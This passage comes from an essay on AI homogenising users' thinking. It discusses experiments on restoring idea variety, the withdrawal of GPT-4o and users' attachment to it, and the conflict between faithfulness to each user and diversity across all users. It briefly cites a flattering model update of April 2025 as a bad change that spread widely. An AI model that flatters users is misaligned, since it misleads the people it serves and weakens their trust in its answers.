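Francesco Branda uses the term *Thinkframe* for a system, such as a social network or a collaborative platform, in which AI shapes what many connected people pay attention to and how they interpret it. Bianchini agrees that AI can make people's thinking more uniform. A piece of work may now pass through language models several times, perhaps as a search summary, a list of ideas and an edited draft, and each pass can pull it towards familiar patterns. Branda hopes that involving many people will make such systems more reliable. Bianchini replies that the concept doesn't yet specify what the AI contributes, or how a Thinkframe differs from older examples of distributed cognition.

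Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues argue that people can converge without sharing an environment. Assistants with the same training can push them in the same direction in private conversations. Dong and Yakura's experiment fits this explanation, because its participants worked separately. In everyday life, people could also converge by reading each other's AI-assisted writing. Making social media feeds more varied would then address only part of the problem.

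### Getting variety back

*Diverse AI Personas* repeated Doshi and Hauser's experiment with AI personas that differed from one another. AI ideas no longer made the stories detectably more alike, although there were only 97 stories. Schaeffer and colleagues changed only the wording of the request. When they told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas didn't reliably increase. Dong and Yakura found tentative signs that non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors when they worked with the AI in their own language and translated at the end.

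Personalisation reduces correlated error only if it changes the content of the advice. An assistant that is chatty with one user and formal with another can give both the same mistaken view. Fidelity to each user's own premises often helps to preserve variety, because the answers will then differ where the users do, and more of their mistakes will cancel out.

Another approach is to show people how common a suggestion is. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) tested such an interface with 16 people, 10 of whom agreed that AI making everything more alike was a real concern. One participant worried about depending too much on the AI to avoid the consensus. That worry is reasonable because assistants that all steer away from the most common answer could converge on the second most common.

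### Changing many minds at once

When people share a model, one correction can also reach everyone. If an assistant gives the wrong dose for a medicine, its developer can fix the error for millions of people, which nobody could do for a million notebooks. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when everyone uses one algorithm. A bad change spreads just as widely, as the flattering update of April 2025 did.

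OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o shows what such a change is like for users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gives the dates. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it after users objected. In September the company confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Its stated reason was that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though that was hundreds of thousands of people.

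Some users had built their work around GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first withdrawal. About 13% described practical dependence, and 27% described emotional attachment. One person called GPT-4o "my partner in my creative business" and said that losing it without notice was a huge blow. Others objected mainly to losing the choice of model.

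Wu used a language model to sort 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Only 11% mentioned personalised support or a shared history of working together. These users seem to have valued something in the weights that stored notes alone couldn't preserve. The posts came from 6,270 accounts that had joined a campaign, so these users aren't typical of ChatGPT's users.

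Otto would be alone in losing his notebook, whereas GPT-4o's users all lost the model on the same day, so they could organise. The first time this happened, they got the model back. But people rarely have long to adapt to a model. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT less than a month after GPT-4o, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

### Faithful to each user, costly for everyone

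Suppose 100 researchers have the same evidence about what causes a disease, and on that evidence one explanation has a 60% chance of being right and a rival has a 40% chance. Each researcher asks an assistant which one to investigate. An assistant that is faithful to their reasoning recommends the more likely explanation every time. If they all follow its advice, there is a 40% chance that nobody is working on the right one.

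Medicine would benefit if some of the researchers studied the rival. But an assistant that told 40 of them that the rival was more likely would be deceiving them about their own evidence. It could instead tell them all that most of their colleagues are getting the same recommendation. Some might then choose the rival because they want to be first or care about the field as a whole, but others would have no such reason. As Hedden and Raghavan observe about shopping, nobody wants to buy a car that is probably worse just so that later customers can learn from it.

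The conflict disappears when a user's reasons leave the choice open, as with the diner's three wines, because her AI glasses can then pick one at random. But even then, no goal that concerns only one user and one AI can guarantee variety across users. Suppose one company's software picks a wine at random for each diner, while another's picks one at random each morning and suggests it to everyone that day. Under both designs, each diner has a one in three chance of being offered each wine, so nobody could tell the designs apart by studying one diner and her glasses.

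The extension goals all concern one person and one AI, so both designs can meet them equally well. The same is true of intent alignment, unless the diner wants her choice to differ from other people's. In that case, her glasses need access to the suggestions other diners' glasses are making.

Protecting variety therefore requires a goal for the whole population of users, and only someone who can compare users can check whether it is met. A developer could ask volunteers with different views to answer the same questions, first alone and then with the assistant, and measure how much more alike their answers become. Some added agreement is fine, since everyone who starts from the patient's figures should conclude that her chance of being ill is 9%. The developer should worry when answers converge on questions where the volunteers' own reasons differ, or where those reasons leave several answers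 open.
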